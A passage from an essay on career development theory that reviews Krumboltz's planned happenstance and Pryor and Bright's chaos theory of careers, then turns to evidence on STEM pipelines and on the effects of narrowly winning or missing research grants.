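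Mitchell and her colleagues also saw indecision as open-mindedness, and as a sensible response to not having all the facts. Parsons, and the counsellors who matched people to occupations after him, had treated an undecided client as a problem to solve. But a counsellor who hurries such a client into a choice may cut off the exploration that would have supplied the missing facts.

A Turkish review by Ulaş-Kılıç (2019), in *Kariyer Gelişiminde Yeni Yaklaşımlar*, sets out the counselling in four steps. The counsellor first takes the client's history and asks how unplanned events have affected it, focusing on what the client did before and after each one. This is meant to show that such events are normal and that the client influenced how they turned out. Next, the counsellor helps the client treat surprises as things to explore, since even a phone call can start a relationship or bring useful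 information.

In the third and most distinctive step, the counsellor asks the client to name a chance event they would like to happen and what they could do now to make it more likely. The counsellor also asks how the client's life will change if they act, and how it will change if they do nothing. In the last step, the two work on whatever is stopping the client, often a belief such as "I'm too old to start again", and discuss how others have got past similar obstacles.

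Counsellors who use the theory can still give clients an interest inventory, the standard questionnaire for matching people to occupations, but they treat the results as material for discussion. Krumboltz objected to the usual method because clients rate activities they have never tried, and because he thought interests keep changing. So a counsellor might ask a client with no interest in statistics how they could develop one.

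### What the 2009 version added

Krumboltz revised the theory in 2009 and called it Happenstance Learning Theory. The 1999 paper had added chance to career counselling, and the new version changed the purpose of counselling from helping people choose an occupation to helping them learn to take actions that lead to more satisfying lives. Krumboltz wrote that what people should be when they grow up "need not and should not be planned in advance".

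He also proposed a stricter test of counselling, based on what the client does after leaving the office. By this standard, counselling has failed if a client leaves cheerful and decided but then does nothing, while a client who leaves undecided but has phoned three people by the weekend is making progress.

By 2015 Krumboltz was telling counsellors that clients should talk to lots of people, help others with their tasks, apply for whatever jobs were open, and never make a permanent occupational choice. That last piece of advice is hard to reconcile with work that takes years of training, such as surgery, which requires a commitment of a decade or so. The University of St Andrews' student guide, *Planned Happenstance; or, not having a plan*, gives a milder reading, in which Krumboltz accepted that some plans help, especially short-term ones.

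### Tony and Robin

In *Thoughts on Theories* (Neault, Pickerell and colleagues, 2013), Krumboltz explained how he would counsel an invented client, Tony. Tony is 46 and manages a marketing team of 15 at a telecommunications firm that has spent 18 months restructuring. His brother has just died of a heart attack at 50, and his best friend has cancer. Tony used to want a director's job but now wonders whether to take a different path. His partner, Jacques, is the main earner and will support whatever Tony decides.

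Krumboltz would first make sure that Tony felt understood. Then he would say that Tony had to do something to make any progress, and admit that he himself didn't know what. They would list possible first steps together, and Tony would choose one and say by what date and time he would do it. Krumboltz would ask for an email about how it went and promise to be at his computer looking for it at noon the following Thursday. He was counting on clients liking to please their counsellors. Later sessions would cover what Tony had learned and what he would do next.

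Krumboltz didn't say what Tony might choose. Suppose Tony phones a former colleague who left telecommunications to work for a hospital charity. The colleague might mention a vacancy, or Tony might learn that the charity is restructuring too and that he is better off where he is. Under the theory, either result would count as useful learning.

A filmed session from 1997 shows Krumboltz counselling a real client, Robin, about a problem unrelated to work. Wakimoto (2015) translated the transcript into Japanese in *Planned Happenstance Theory の展開と実践*. Robin's mother-in-law belittled her and turned up unannounced. Robin and Krumboltz listed five options, crossed out three, and rehearsed a phone call asking the mother-in-law to ring before visiting. Krumboltz first played Robin, then a mother-in-law nastier than the real one. Robin realised that her husband should listen in on the real call, and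 said she would try it.

Wakimoto points out that Krumboltz never directly raised the subject of chance. The session consisted of sympathy, a list of options, a rehearsal and a promise. Many counsellors with no theory of luck work in much the same way. If clients like Tony and Robin do better afterwards, it could be because somebody got them to act, whether or not they learned anything about chance.

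### How many people name a chance event

The usual evidence that chance matters comes from surveys. Ulaş-Kılıç reports that Betsworth and Hansen (1996) found, from the career stories of older adults, that unexpected events had affected about two-thirds of the adults. Bright, Pryor and Harpham (2005) surveyed 772 school and university students, 69% of whom said that chance events had influenced their career decisions. In Andreas Hirschi's 2010 study of Swiss adolescents moving from school to work, most also reported such an influence.

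These results are fairly consistent for groups at such different ages, but they depend heavily on what counts as a chance event. *Plan for the Unplanned* (Ai, 2022) expands on Betsworth and Hansen's categories to list nine types, including family influence, encouragement from senior professionals, and experience from volunteering or summer jobs. Almost everyone has had at least one of these by age 30. Bandura's narrower definition requires two separate chains of events to cross by chance, which would exclude a parent's advice and most summer jobs.

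The way researchers ask about chance events also affects the answers they get. *A qualitative study of graduate student emotional and cognitive processing* gave 39 life science students a definition of a chance event, "an unplanned or unpredictable event", and a list of types from earlier research before they described their own. A list helps people remember events, but it also shows them what sort of answer the researchers want. Without the definition and list, the students would probably have reported fewer events.

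Hindsight is harder to deal with. Peake and McDowall (2012), in *A narrative analysis of career transition themes and outcomes*, interviewed seven people aged 33 to 46 about their working lives. None described starting out with a clear career plan. One woman said she would never have left arts marketing for occupational therapy if she hadn't become pregnant unexpectedly, but she had already begun to find the marketing job meaningless. She might eventually have left even without the pregnancy, and she can't know whether she would have.

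The sample was also bound to contain a lot of disruption, because Peake and McDowall chose people who had made a major career change in the previous seven years, which excluded anyone who had stayed in one career. Surveys of successful people have a similar problem, because they leave out people who took the same chances and failed. Wakimoto attributes to Krumboltz a finding that 80% of the turning points in successful people's careers came from chance, but doesn't give the number of people surveyed or the question they answered.

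Even a perfect survey would not show what would have happened otherwise. Someone who goes to twenty events and meets a future employer at the fourteenth will truthfully call it luck, even though, under the invented odds above, they had an 88% chance of making at least one useful contact over the twenty events.

For the same reason, the surveys don't show how many people bypass a funnel. A student might hear about an AI safety course from a stranger on a train, take the course, win a fellowship and get a job. The student would report that chance had changed their career, even though they had passed through every stage in order. A large share of people entering by another route would be evidence against the funnel, but the share who name a chance event also includes people like this student.

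### Does the advice work?

By Krumboltz's own test, a trial of happenstance counselling should measure what clients do afterwards, but studies of the theory seldom do. Vo, Beck Dallaghan and colleagues (2021), in *Planning for Happenstance*, ran a 90-minute workshop for 45 people, mostly medical teachers who advise students. They had interviewed 24 paediatricians about career turning points, and luck had come up repeatedly. At the end of the workshop, participants rated how much they agreed with several statements now and how much they remembered agreeing beforehand. Average agreement that indecision is open-mindedness rather than a problem to fix rose from 3.5 to 4.6 out of 5.

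People who have just enjoyed a workshop may remember their earlier views as more backward than they were. The study also had no control group, and nobody checked whether the teachers later advised students differently. Vo and colleagues accept that changing behaviour takes more than one workshop.

Ulaş-Kılıç cites a 2006 study by Chien, Fischer and Biller in which a course based on planned happenstance increased university students' career competencies. The results were weaker for informational interviews, in which a student asks people about their work without applying for a job. College students who did the interviews gained more on every measure than a comparison group who did none, but the differences weren't statistically significant, so the interviews may have had a small benefit or none. No large randomised trial seems to have compared happenstance counselling with ordinary counselling.

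Researchers have done much more with a questionnaire, the Planned Happenstance Career Inventory. Its Korean developers reduced 130 statements to 25, five for each skill, and tested them on undergraduates. Respondents rate from 1 to 5 how much they agree that, for example, their future is full of possibilities. Answers from 262 American students fell into the same five groups, and *The Ability to Manage Unexpected Events and the Vocational Identity* (Sica, Ponticorvo and Di Palma, 2022) found those groups again among 472 Italian undergraduates.

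People seem able to report on the five skills separately, but not all of the skills are related. In the Italian sample, persistence and risk-taking were closely related, while flexibility was almost unrelated to either. This makes sense for persistence, since a person who sticks to a course through every setback isn't changing it.

Two findings in this research fit the theory poorly. Students with high scores tend to have explored and committed themselves more, so happenstance skills often accompany the settled choices that Krumboltz thought unnecessary. Also, according to a study that Sica and colleagues cite, curiosity, flexibility, persistence and optimism declined as young people moved from education into work. The decline may simply be an effect of starting a first job. But if skills can fall as circumstances get harder, a high score may partly reflect easy circumstances, and a correlation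 between skills and success can't show which came first.

Conventional career counselling has a better record, at least on its own measures. Susan Whiston and colleagues pooled 57 studies in a 2017 meta-analysis and found an average benefit of about 0.35 standard deviations, which means the average person who got help scored higher than about 64% of those who didn't. Support from the counsellor was among the parts of counselling that mattered most, and Krumboltz waiting at his computer for Tony's email is a good example. Happenstance counselling may therefore work about as well as other kinds, and for the same reasons.

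However, most of the outcomes in that meta-analysis were questionnaire scores, such as how confident people felt about choosing a career, which don't meet Krumboltz's test either. *Unlocking Young Women's Potential* (Asri) reports a randomised trial that measured later outcomes. The trial included more than 6,000 students, mostly girls, in Indian cities, and gave a 10-hour career exploration programme to some schools and not others. The programme improved students' planning for the future and made their own interests count for more in their career choices. But there was no sign of a medium-term effect on how much they invested in education or skills, so it seems much easier to change what people say about their careers than what they do.

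### Can anything count against it?

Critics can fairly object that planned happenstance explains every outcome. If Tony stays in telecommunications and becomes a director, he persisted. If he leaves and likes his new job, he was flexible, and if he hates it, he has learned something. Krumboltz encouraged this reading when he wrote that where an action will lead "can never be predicted". Because the theory doesn't predict what will happen to anyone, no single career can refute it.

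A good answer to this is to treat the theory as advice, which can be tested. If counsellors assigned half their clients at random to make ten exploratory phone calls, and a year later those clients had no more job offers and no more satisfying work than the rest, the advice would be wrong. Krumboltz would probably have accepted such a trial. In the discussion after the 1997 session, he said that he wasn't attached to theory and that theories were only templates for working out where a session was heading. But treating the theory as advice lowers its status to a proposal about what might help, and its main prediction is still largely untested.

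The advice is also harder for some people to follow than for others. Tony can afford to experiment because Jacques earns more than he does and would back him if he quit. Ulaş-Kılıç describes a different client, Derya, who is 33 and has a degree in geological engineering. She moved abroad when she married and has worked at a stall in a shopping centre for about three years. She relies on her husband for money and health insurance, and wants a job that provides both. When her counsellor asks what has surprised her in life, she says she didn't expect to go so long without finding proper work. Optimism may help her keep looking, but it won't make employers recognise her degree.

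*Planned Happenstance Skills in Transition Planning for Students with Exceptionalities* reports research suggesting that young people with disabilities are less equipped to use chance events and more at risk from harmful ones. The article proposes teaching them the five skills. That might well help them use chance events, but it doesn't address their greater risk from harmful ones.

Defenders can rightly reply that exploring carries very small risks. Krumboltz's clients make a phone call or send an email, and most people can risk that. Taking up an opportunity they find is often a bigger risk, since it may mean resigning, moving house or working unpaid for a few months. Counsellors can keep the first steps small, but the theory leaves clients to bear the risk and expense of the later ones.

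## The chaos theory of careers, from 2003

Planned happenstance is advice on how to respond to chance events, but it does little to explain why careers are so hard to predict. In two 2003 papers, the Australian career researchers Robert Pryor and Jim Bright proposed an explanation. They argued that a career is a complex system of the kind mathematicians call chaotic, in which small events can have large and unpredictable effects.

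### Chaos in mathematics

In mathematics, chaos means behaviour that follows a fixed rule, with no luck involved, but still can't be predicted far ahead because tiny differences at the start keep growing. Mathematicians call this growth sensitive dependence on initial conditions, and the popular name is the butterfly effect. Sander and Yorke (2015) treat it as one of several aspects of chaos.

A simple example is the logistic map:

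x(next) = 4x(1 − x)

The rule takes a number between 0 and 1, and each result becomes the next input. Starting from 0.400, the first step gives 4 × 0.400 × 0.600 = 0.960, and the second gives 4 × 0.960 × 0.040 = 0.1536. A second run starts from 0.401, as if someone had measured the first value slightly wrong.

| Step | Path from 0.400 | Path from 0.401 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4000 | 0.4010 | 0.0010 |
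| 2 | 0.1536 | 0.1507 | 0.0029 |
| 4 | 0.9984 | 0.9994 | 0.0010 |
| 6 | 0.0255 | 0.0090 | 0.0165 |
| 8 | 0.3577 | 0.1375 | 0.2202 |
| 9 | 0.9190 | 0.4743 | 0.4447 |
| 10 | 0.2979 | 0.9974 | 0.6995 |

For the first few steps, knowing one path is enough to predict the other well, and at step 4 the gap between them is back to its starting size. By step 10 one path is at 0.30 and the other is almost at 1, and knowing the first no longer helps predict the second.

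On average, a small gap in this map doubles at every step until it is about as wide as the range allows. Ten doublings multiply it by 1,024, so a gap of 0.001 takes about ten steps to matter. For the same reason, knowing the starting value a thousand times more accurately would extend a forecast by only about ten steps. The Lyapunov exponent measures the average rate at which gaps grow, and lecture slides from the Santa Fe Institute (2011) give a positive exponent as a signature of chaos.

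In *Probabilities and Possibilities*, Pryor, Amundson and Bright compare careers to the weather. Climates and seasons have a recognisable order, but a forecast for one place on one day is little better than a guess beyond about a week.

### A person as a system

Pryor and Bright objected to theories that oversimplify people, such as John Holland's matching theory, which reduces a person's interests to a three-letter code, and Super's, which reduces a working life to a set of ages and stages. *The Chaos Theory of Careers* (Bright and Pryor, 2019) describes a person as a set of parts that keep influencing one another, inside a family, a profession and an economy that are also changing. People are open systems in this theory because outside events affect them all the time. Bright and Pryor contrast them with a traffic light, which they call a closed system because every part is known in advance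 and nothing outside affects it.

In such a system, an effect needn't be proportional to its cause. The Australian skater Harley Windsor found the sport at nine, when his mother took a wrong turn and stopped at a McDonald's opposite an ice rink. He went on to skate at the 2018 Winter Olympics. Bright and Pryor add that a large change can also make hardly any difference, though people notice this less.

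The theory's main tool is the attractor. In mathematics, an attractor is a set of states that a system settles into, as a swinging weight settles at the bottom of its arc. Pryor and Bright use the word for four ways people limit their own behaviour. Most of the physical comparisons below are theirs. The career examples follow *Kaos Yaklaşımına Dayalı Kariyer Gelişimini Destekleme Programı* (Özaydın and Siyez, 2023), a Turkish study of a course based on the theory.

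| Attractor | Comparison | Career example |
|---|---|---|
| Point | Water running out through a plughole | A new secondary-school pupil settles on one university department and won't think about any other |
| Pendulum | A weight swinging between two positions | An applicant is torn between medicine and engineering and considers nothing else |
| Torus | Engine cylinders firing in a set order | A civil servant repeats the same routine for years, wants to change, and doesn't |
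| Strange | The weather, which keeps to a pattern but never quite repeats | A passenger applies for a job through somebody they met on a bus |

Bright and Pryor see the point, pendulum and torus attractors as attempts to make an open system behave like a closed one. These attempts work for a while, as when a deadline gets people moving or a routine saves effort, but they fail when a key colleague falls ill or the rules stop fitting the job. Bright and Pryor put Holland's matching under the point attractor and Super's cycle under the torus. A talent funnel would presumably also fall under the point attractor, since it directs everybody towards one end point.

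The strange attractor is the one they want clients to recognise in themselves. Its patterns are fractal. In mathematics, a fractal is a shape whose parts resemble the whole, as a short stretch of coastline resembles a long one. In a career, it is a pattern that recurs but is never exactly the same. Someone might notice that they have left three quite different jobs when the work became routine. The theory also treats personality as a fractal, stable in outline although people mellow or harden with age.

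Sometimes the whole pattern of a career breaks down, which Pryor and Bright call a phase shift. Özaydın and Siyez describe a person who has been unhappy at work for years but afraid to leave, then resigns on the spot after a minor quarrel with colleagues and looks for something new. An external event, such as a serious road accident, can have the same effect.

### Small trials and survivable failures

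Much of the counselling overlaps with planned happenstance. Pryor and Bright want clients to develop "luck readiness", which includes flexibility, persistence, optimism and risk-taking, all on Krumboltz's list. They say more than he did about failure, which they consider almost inevitable at some point in a career. They want counsellors to help clients fail less often, survive failure and learn from it.

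That leads them to prefer small experiments to a permanent career plan. For example, a nurse thinking of becoming a data analyst could take an evening course and analyse one set of figures for her ward before she resigns. If she hates it, she has lost a few weeks. Commitments also stay provisional. Times Higher Education's *Introducing the Chaos Theory of Careers and how it can help students* cites a recommendation from the American careers association NCDA to set "fuzzy goals", which are flexible and short-term.

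Bright and Pryor still teach planning, but as a set of skills that includes pausing, abandoning and reviving a plan. Like Krumboltz, they still use interest questionnaires. They also allow for emergencies, since a client who has run out of money may need any available job before discussing what they really want.

Pryor and colleagues divide the counselling work into two ways of thinking, convergent and emergent. A client with too many options needs more convergent thinking, which narrows them down to what is probable. A manager made redundant after fifteen years in one specialised trade, who can't see any options, needs more emergent thinking, which opens up what is possible. Sometimes the counsellor can combine the choices, so that an applicant torn between medicine and engineering looks into medical technology.

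One error they warn about is forgetting to multiply the probabilities of a plan's steps. If a plan has four steps and each has an independent 70% chance of working, the whole plan has only a 24% chance (0.7⁴). The same calculation that gives the share of people who get through a talent funnel also gives one person's chance of getting through. This is a good argument for having a backup plan, and it doesn't depend on chaos theory.

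Their "Wotif" exercise gives students practice at making backup plans. Each student names a goal and works through a series of what-ifs. The Australian careers teacher Anthony Borg built a classroom version, described in *The Butterfly Model of Careers* (Borg, 2015). Students get a sheet with a figure of eight on its side, folded so that only the left loop shows. They mark their plans for the next year or two on that loop. Then they unfold the sheet, receive a random card describing an unplanned event, and use the right loop to work out a route back to a plan.

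### Trials in universities and schools

The best test is still McKay, Bright and Pryor's *Finding order and direction from chaos* (2005). They randomly assigned 60 students who had sought career advice from a university service to chaos counselling, trait matching or a waiting list, with 20 in each group if the groups were equal. Trait matching, an approach that goes back to Parsons, used a questionnaire Pryor had written. Each counselled student had one individual session.

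In Borg's account of the trial, students filled in two questionnaires before the session, 90 minutes after it, and again after 30 days. One measured irrational thoughts about careers. The other measured students' confidence in doing the tasks a career decision requires, such as choosing a goal or finding information about jobs. Both kinds of counselling helped at first. A month later, irrational thoughts had fallen further in the chaos group and risen in the matching group. The chaos group had kept its gains in confidence, while the matching group had kept only its gains on choosing goals. Students' ratings of the matching sessions also fell over the month, while their ratings of the chaos sessions did not fall.

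This was a properly randomised comparison with an active rival treatment. Planned happenstance has not had such a test. But two of the three researchers had invented the treatment that did better. *Existential and Chaos Theory* (Bland and Roberts-Pittman, 2013), a sympathetic review from outside the group, raises the possibility that the researchers' allegiance affected the result, and calls for replications with follow-ups of a year or more. The thoughts questionnaire is also a problem, because if it counts belief in one perfect career as irrational, a session that teaches people to expect uncertainty comes close to teaching them the answers.

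In a second study from 2005, 42 university students watched a video about chaos and careers. Their confidence rose and remained higher a week later, but Borg mentions no comparison group.

Borg then ran four comparisons in Australian secondary schools, with Bright and Pryor as thesis supervisors. In each, one class had a lesson based on chaos theory and another had one based on trait matching. The first comparison had groups of 33 and 34 pupils, with an average age of 15. Borg used existing classes and did not randomise individual pupils. Borg also taught careers at the school where the series began. Both lessons usually raised confidence straight away, and after 28 days the chaos classes had usually kept more of the gain. Trait matching tended to do a little better on choosing goals.

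The differences were small. In the last comparison, at a different school, the chaos class gained 4.6 points immediately and another 1.2 by day 28, while the matching class gained 6.7 and then lost 3.3. The chaos class's net gain was therefore about 2.4 points larger, on a scale from 25 to 125.

Borg also asked the pupils how much they had explored careers over the previous three months. Their answers were higher five minutes after the lesson than before it, although too little time had passed for them to have done much more exploring. Borg suspects that they were reporting intentions. Enthusiasm after the lesson may also have raised their confidence scores. This strengthens the case for Krumboltz's test of what people do once they have left the room, but none of these trials followed people into jobs.

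The result from outside Australia is less encouraging. Özaydın and Siyez randomly assigned 16 Turkish counselling students to their course or a control group, eight to each. The course had no significant effect on students' confidence, expectations of their future work, or distress about careers. Those who took it still said it had helped them a lot, which shows how far people's praise for a course can differ from their scores. With groups this small, only a very large effect was likely to reach significance, so the study doesn't refute the earlier trial.

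### How adults deal with uncertainty

Most of this research is on students. *How do chance and uncertainty influence the career development of adults?* (Torpy, 2017), another thesis that Bright and Pryor supervised, combined four surveys, 19 long interviews and a focus group. The adults Torpy interviewed seldom worked out the best course of action when something unexpected happened. Instead, they used their values and intuition to find one that was good enough, which gave them a short-term plan where they had had none. This is close to what Pryor and Bright recommend, and people were apparently doing it without a counsellor. But Torpy recruited people who said a chance event had affected their careers, so the interviews can't show how common the approach is.

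Torpy also gave people short career stories and asked whether each contained a chance event. Their answers differed a good deal. Torpy suggests that part of the population fails to recognize chance events, in which case the usual survey figure of about 60% is too low. The disagreement could equally mean that researchers are counting too much as chance.

### Where the mathematics stops

Chaos is hard to measure from events that people can't agree on. To show sensitive dependence in careers, a researcher would first have to define the state of a career in numbers. Goldstein (2017), in *Attractors and Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, makes the same point about attractors, which can't be understood without a state space, the set of all possible conditions of the system. The researcher would then need to find pairs of people who started very close together and show that the gap between them tended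 to grow exponentially. The rate of that growth, called the Lyapunov exponent, is a long-term average, which is hard to estimate from a working life that may contain only a dozen jobs.

Bright and Pryor, Torpy, and Özaydın and Siyez cite surveys of chance events, interviews and counselling trials, but none of the studies they discuss appears to have attempted this. Harley Windsor's story can't substitute for such a study, because nobody knows what he would have done if his mother had taken the right turn, and most wrong turns have no particular consequence. For now, chaos in careers is an analogy. Bland and Roberts-Pittman, who like the theory, describe its language as an "allegory" and the butterfly effect as a metaphor.

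The analogy is also loose. Bright and Pryor associate chaos with open systems and treat closed ones as predictable, but the logistic map is a closed system that is chaotic, even though its one rule is fully known and nothing outside affects it. Their use of the torus is slightly off as well. Mathematicians use a torus to describe motion that combines cycles with mismatched periods, so that it never exactly repeats. An engine that fires in the same order each time has a limit cycle instead, which James Madison University's *Attractors* illustrates with a clock pendulum. Pryor and colleagues' comparison of a phase shift to water freezing also has a problem, because freezing is sudden but happens at a known temperature.

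Pryor and Bright describe people as complex dynamical systems literally, and would resist the word "analogy". They wanted a theory that was consistent with "the way in which the whole universe operated". Bright and Pryor respond to the complaint that the theory is complicated and abstract by saying that this is inevitable if a theory is to reflect life as people live it, and that anything less distorts it. They add that Holland's and Super's ideas remain useful within the larger theory, as accounts of the stable parts of a career. On practical grounds, they argue that a counsellor who only hears that life is complex will go back to setting goals and drawing up fixed plans, and that the attractors give the counsellor something else to use.

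The practical argument is the best of these. A counsellor can recognise that a client is stuck between two options without calculating a Lyapunov exponent, and "pendulum" is a useful name for that pattern. The argument from complexity is weaker, because a theory can account for unpredictability without being complicated. The logistic map, for example, is a very simple model that produces unpredictable behaviour.

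### Chaos, randomness and missing information

Even the best assessments predict only modestly well how people will fare, and Bright and Pryor attribute this to complexity. It may instead be that people lack information somebody else has, or that the outcome is random. Each cause calls for different advice.

Suppose a chemist wants to know whether she will be working in drug safety in five years. Perhaps the main local employer is about to close its laboratory, and its staff know but she doesn't. She is missing information that could change her forecast, and she has no reason to accept that uncertainty when she could call and ask.

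Perhaps instead forty equally good people apply for each job, and the panels in effect choose at random. In that case she can't predict who will be chosen, however much research she does. She should apply for more jobs and keep enough savings to last through a run of bad luck.

If her career is chaotic, everything that happens to her has a cause, but small causes compound. The project she joins in her first week determines whom she works with, which determines what she hears about next. She can forecast the next few months fairly well but not the fifth year, and extra research extends the forecast only slightly. She should make short plans, revise them often and avoid steps she can't undo. Super wrote that, with enough knowledge, there is no such thing as chance. This is true of a chaotic system in principle, but the logistic map shows why nobody could ever know enough.

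Chaos alone gives her no reason to expect good luck. If a small action can have large effects in any direction, one more conversation might lead to a job or make her miss one. The reason to have that conversation is Bandura's argument that contacts improve a person's odds on average.

Real careers probably involve all these kinds of uncertainty at once, and neither the surveys in which most people name a chance event nor the counselling trials can separate them. A small experiment such as the nurse's would be sensible whichever kind she faced, because it uncovers missing information, gives her another draw in the lottery and commits her only for a short time. Pryor and Bright's advice could therefore be excellent even if no career is chaotic in the mathematical sense.

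Chaos in individual careers would not be enough to invalidate a talent funnel, because the proportion of people who reach a stage can be predictable even when individual paths are not. Almost any path of the logistic map (at r = 4) spends a third of its steps above 0.75 in the long run. If 1,000 paths start from scattered points, about 333 of them will be above 0.75 after a few dozen steps, though nobody could have predicted which ones.

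Unstable rates would be more damaging, and Borg has a little evidence about them. Borg telephoned most of two successive year groups from the same Australian school, 18 months after each had left, and asked whether they were doing what they had planned in their final year. In the first group, 48% of 58 people said no, compared with 73% of 51 people in the second. Chance alone would seldom produce so large a difference in groups of that size, but Borg asked dozens of questions, and a few were likely to differ by chance.

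## What studies of scientists found about pipelines and selection gates, 2003 to 2026

Two year groups from one Australian school are too few to show whether a funnel's rates hold steady. Science has a much longer record, because American planners have counted future scientists in stages since the 1970s. Their model, which they called a pipeline, ran from school mathematics through a science degree and graduate study to a job in STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). Anyone who left along the way counted as a leak.

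In the 1980s, analysts at the National Science Foundation, a US government research funder, used a pipeline model to predict that the country would have 675,000 too few graduates by 2006. They assumed that a fixed percentage of students would take up science and engineering. The shortage did not occur. After changes to immigration law in 1990 and 1992, STEM courses gained many more foreign students, who had never been in the American school pipeline. A congressional committee concluded in 1992 that the foundation had deliberately ignored valid criticism of the model.

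The rates at which women left the pipeline also changed. Sue Berryman, who brought the model into statistical research in 1983, found that the United States lost women mostly at the end, on the way to a PhD. In *The bachelor's to Ph.D. STEM pipeline no longer leaks more women*, Miller and Wai (2015) reviewed thirty years of data on the step from bachelor's degree to PhD and found that women were no longer more likely than men to leave.

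### Scientists who missed the early stages

The sociologists Yu Xie and Kimberlee Shauman published the first thorough test of the pipeline in their 2003 book *Women in Science*, which draws on 17 national data sets. They found that girls took as much mathematics and science at school as boys and got better grades, which contradicted the usual explanation that women were scarce in science because girls took too little of both subjects. Test scores didn't explain the gap in degree choices either.

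They then compared what students had expected to study with the degrees they earned. Most women with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering had expected to study something else and switched during college. Differences in how often men and women took this late route accounted for almost half of the gap between them in science and engineering degrees. A policy that only keeps students from leaving the pipeline would miss those who switched in during college.

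Many science graduates, however, never work in science. In 2014 Cannady, Greenwald and Harris studied people who did, using a national study that had followed Americans since 1988, when they were in eighth grade (about age 14). They found that the pipeline model did not describe the careers of nearly half of those who became scientists or engineers.

In a summary of the same paper, UNT Libraries (2014) reported that 72.7% of the 430 people who went into STEM careers had neither taken calculus at school nor shown an early interest in STEM. That is hard to reconcile with the "nearly half" in the paper's abstract, since somebody with neither could hardly have followed the pipeline. The abstract's figure is safer to use. According to the summary, people in computing and the life sciences were also about twice as likely to lack both as physical scientists, mathematicians and engineers were.

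*Reconceptualizing College STEM Pathways* (2026), a newer test by Hal Salzman, Daniel Douglas and Khudodod Khudododov, examined students who entered four-year colleges in 2004 and 2012. About a third of those who started out intending to study STEM graduated in something else, yet each graduating STEM class was larger than the first-year class had been. Newcomers must therefore have made up more than a third of STEM graduates. Just under 20% of the graduates had begun in another subject, so the remaining newcomers had presumably begun undeclared. (The Heldrich Center's *New Research Finds College STEM Pathways Are a Two-Way Street* (2026) includes undeclared students in the 20%, which is inconsistent with newcomers making up more than a third.) The study covers only students who finished a degree within six years, so it leaves out people who started in STEM and dropped out of college.

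Skrentny and Lewis (2021), in *Beyond the “STEM Pipeline”*, used a national survey of American graduates to check who leaves STEM. Many jobs that official lists put outside STEM needed STEM expertise, so some apparent leavers had never left. Even after that correction, many people had left STEM, particularly women and African Americans. Those in unrelated jobs seemed well prepared for them but were dissatisfied. Skrentny and Lewis also found that STEM workers were still commonly learning new technical skills nearly forty years after graduating, which makes it hard to say where the training part of the pipeline ends.

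### The braided river

In a 2021 article for Eos, the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union, six American geoscientists and science educators suggested replacing the pipeline metaphor with a braided river, a wide, shallow river whose channels keep splitting, shifting and rejoining. In this model, people could enter a science career at many points, change paths, slow down, or leave and come back.

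*Reimagining STEM workforce development as a braided river* (Batchelor, Ali and colleagues, 2021) proposes three kinds of change. To give people more ways into STEM, community colleges and research universities would align their entry requirements and help students transfer, and employers would offer short courses, certificates and mentoring to people from other professions. To help mid-career scientists return after time away, funders would set aside money for them and universities would loosen their promotion timetables. Scientists would also have several mentors at once, at every age, so that no single gatekeeper could decide their future.

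Most of this is sensible, but Batchelor and colleagues are arguing for a metaphor and report no trial of any of it. They write that the river "eliminates the need for formal infrastructure", although nearly everything on their list is infrastructure that somebody would have to pay for. They also say little about how many jobs there are for people who complete the journey. The economists Grant Black and Paula Stephan found that courses and enrolments in American bioinformatics rose sharply between 2001 and 2004 while openings in industry largely declined, so adding more ways into that field would have increased competition for jobs.

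### What a cut-off can reveal

Programs with limited places have to reject some applicants, and the effect of rejection is hard to measure. Suppose a fellowship scores applicants out of 100 and admits everyone with 80 or more. Five years later, 40% of the fellows and 5% of the rejected applicants work in the field. That gap of 35 percentage points reflects both the fellowship's effect and how good the two groups already were.

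The method economists call regression discontinuity compares only the applicants who scored 79, just below the cutoff, with those who scored 80. A slightly more generous assessor could have given any of the 79s an 80, so the two groups should be nearly identical in talent, experience and determination. If 25% of the 80s and 15% of the 79s end up in the field, being selected raised an applicant's chances by about 10 percentage points.

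It works only if applicants can't fine-tune their own scores and nothing else changes at 80. Researchers check the first condition by looking for unusually many scores just above 80, and they compare the two groups' earlier records to see whether the groups were alike.

Often the line is blurred, because a panel funds some people below it and passes over some above it. The calculation then needs one more step:

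effect of selection = difference in outcome ÷ difference in share selected

If 90% of people just above the line get places and 10% of those just below do, the two groups differ by 80 percentage points in how many get places. If their outcomes differ by 10 points, the effect of a place is 10 ÷ 0.8, or 12.5 points. This result applies to people near the line and may be quite wrong for someone who scored far from it.

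### Dutch winners pull ahead

Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, applied this method to the main Dutch grants for young scientists. The Matthew effect, a term from the sociologist Robert Merton, means that early success, such as a prize, makes a scientist more successful later than an equally able scientist who didn't have it. The Dutch research council ranks recent PhDs who apply for a €250,000 grant and funds them strictly in rank order. Bol and colleagues compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers.

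| | Just missed | Just won |
|---|---|---|
| Later applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Later won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Were full professors 10 to 16 years on | 19% | 28% |

Within eight years the narrow winners had collected more than twice as much grant money as the near-missers, a difference of about €180,000, not counting the first grant. They had no similar lead in publications or citations, so the money doesn't seem to have made them better scientists by those measures. Bol and colleagues couldn't tell whether later panels treated the first grant as a credential or the grant gave its holders time to write better proposals.

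Part of the gap arose because near-missers applied for the mid-career grant less often than earlier winners did, not because they had left academia or moved abroad. Among those who applied, 25% of near-missers (10 of 40) won the grant, compared with 44% of earlier winners (26 of 59). If near-missers had applied as often as winners and kept their own success rate, about 15% of them would have won, closing roughly 30% of the gap. If they are instead given the winners' success rate first, their lower application rate accounts for about half the gap. Bol and colleagues suggest telling people how close they came, which would cost almost nothing.

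A 2026 study of British medical researchers, *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, also found that, overall, winners of early-career grants brought in more research income afterwards but did no better on other academic measures. Among women, however, winners gained more in citations and influence than those who didn't win.

### American near-missers who came back

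*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared 561 scientists who narrowly won an R01 grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1990 and 2005 with 623 who narrowly missed one. All of them had first applied to the NIH within the previous three years. The NIH funds most of its independent biomedical researchers through the R01, which averaged $1.3 million over five years in the period studied. The two groups didn't differ on 11 measures of their background, including sex and earlier publications and citations.

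A near miss led some applicants to leave the NIH system. The share still active the following year was about 11 percentage points lower among near-missers, and Wang and colleagues estimate that the setback added 12.6 percentage points to the chance of disappearing from the system permanently within ten years. Disappearing means only that they no longer applied for or held NIH grants, though people often describe it as leaving science. Some will have found funding elsewhere or gone into industry.

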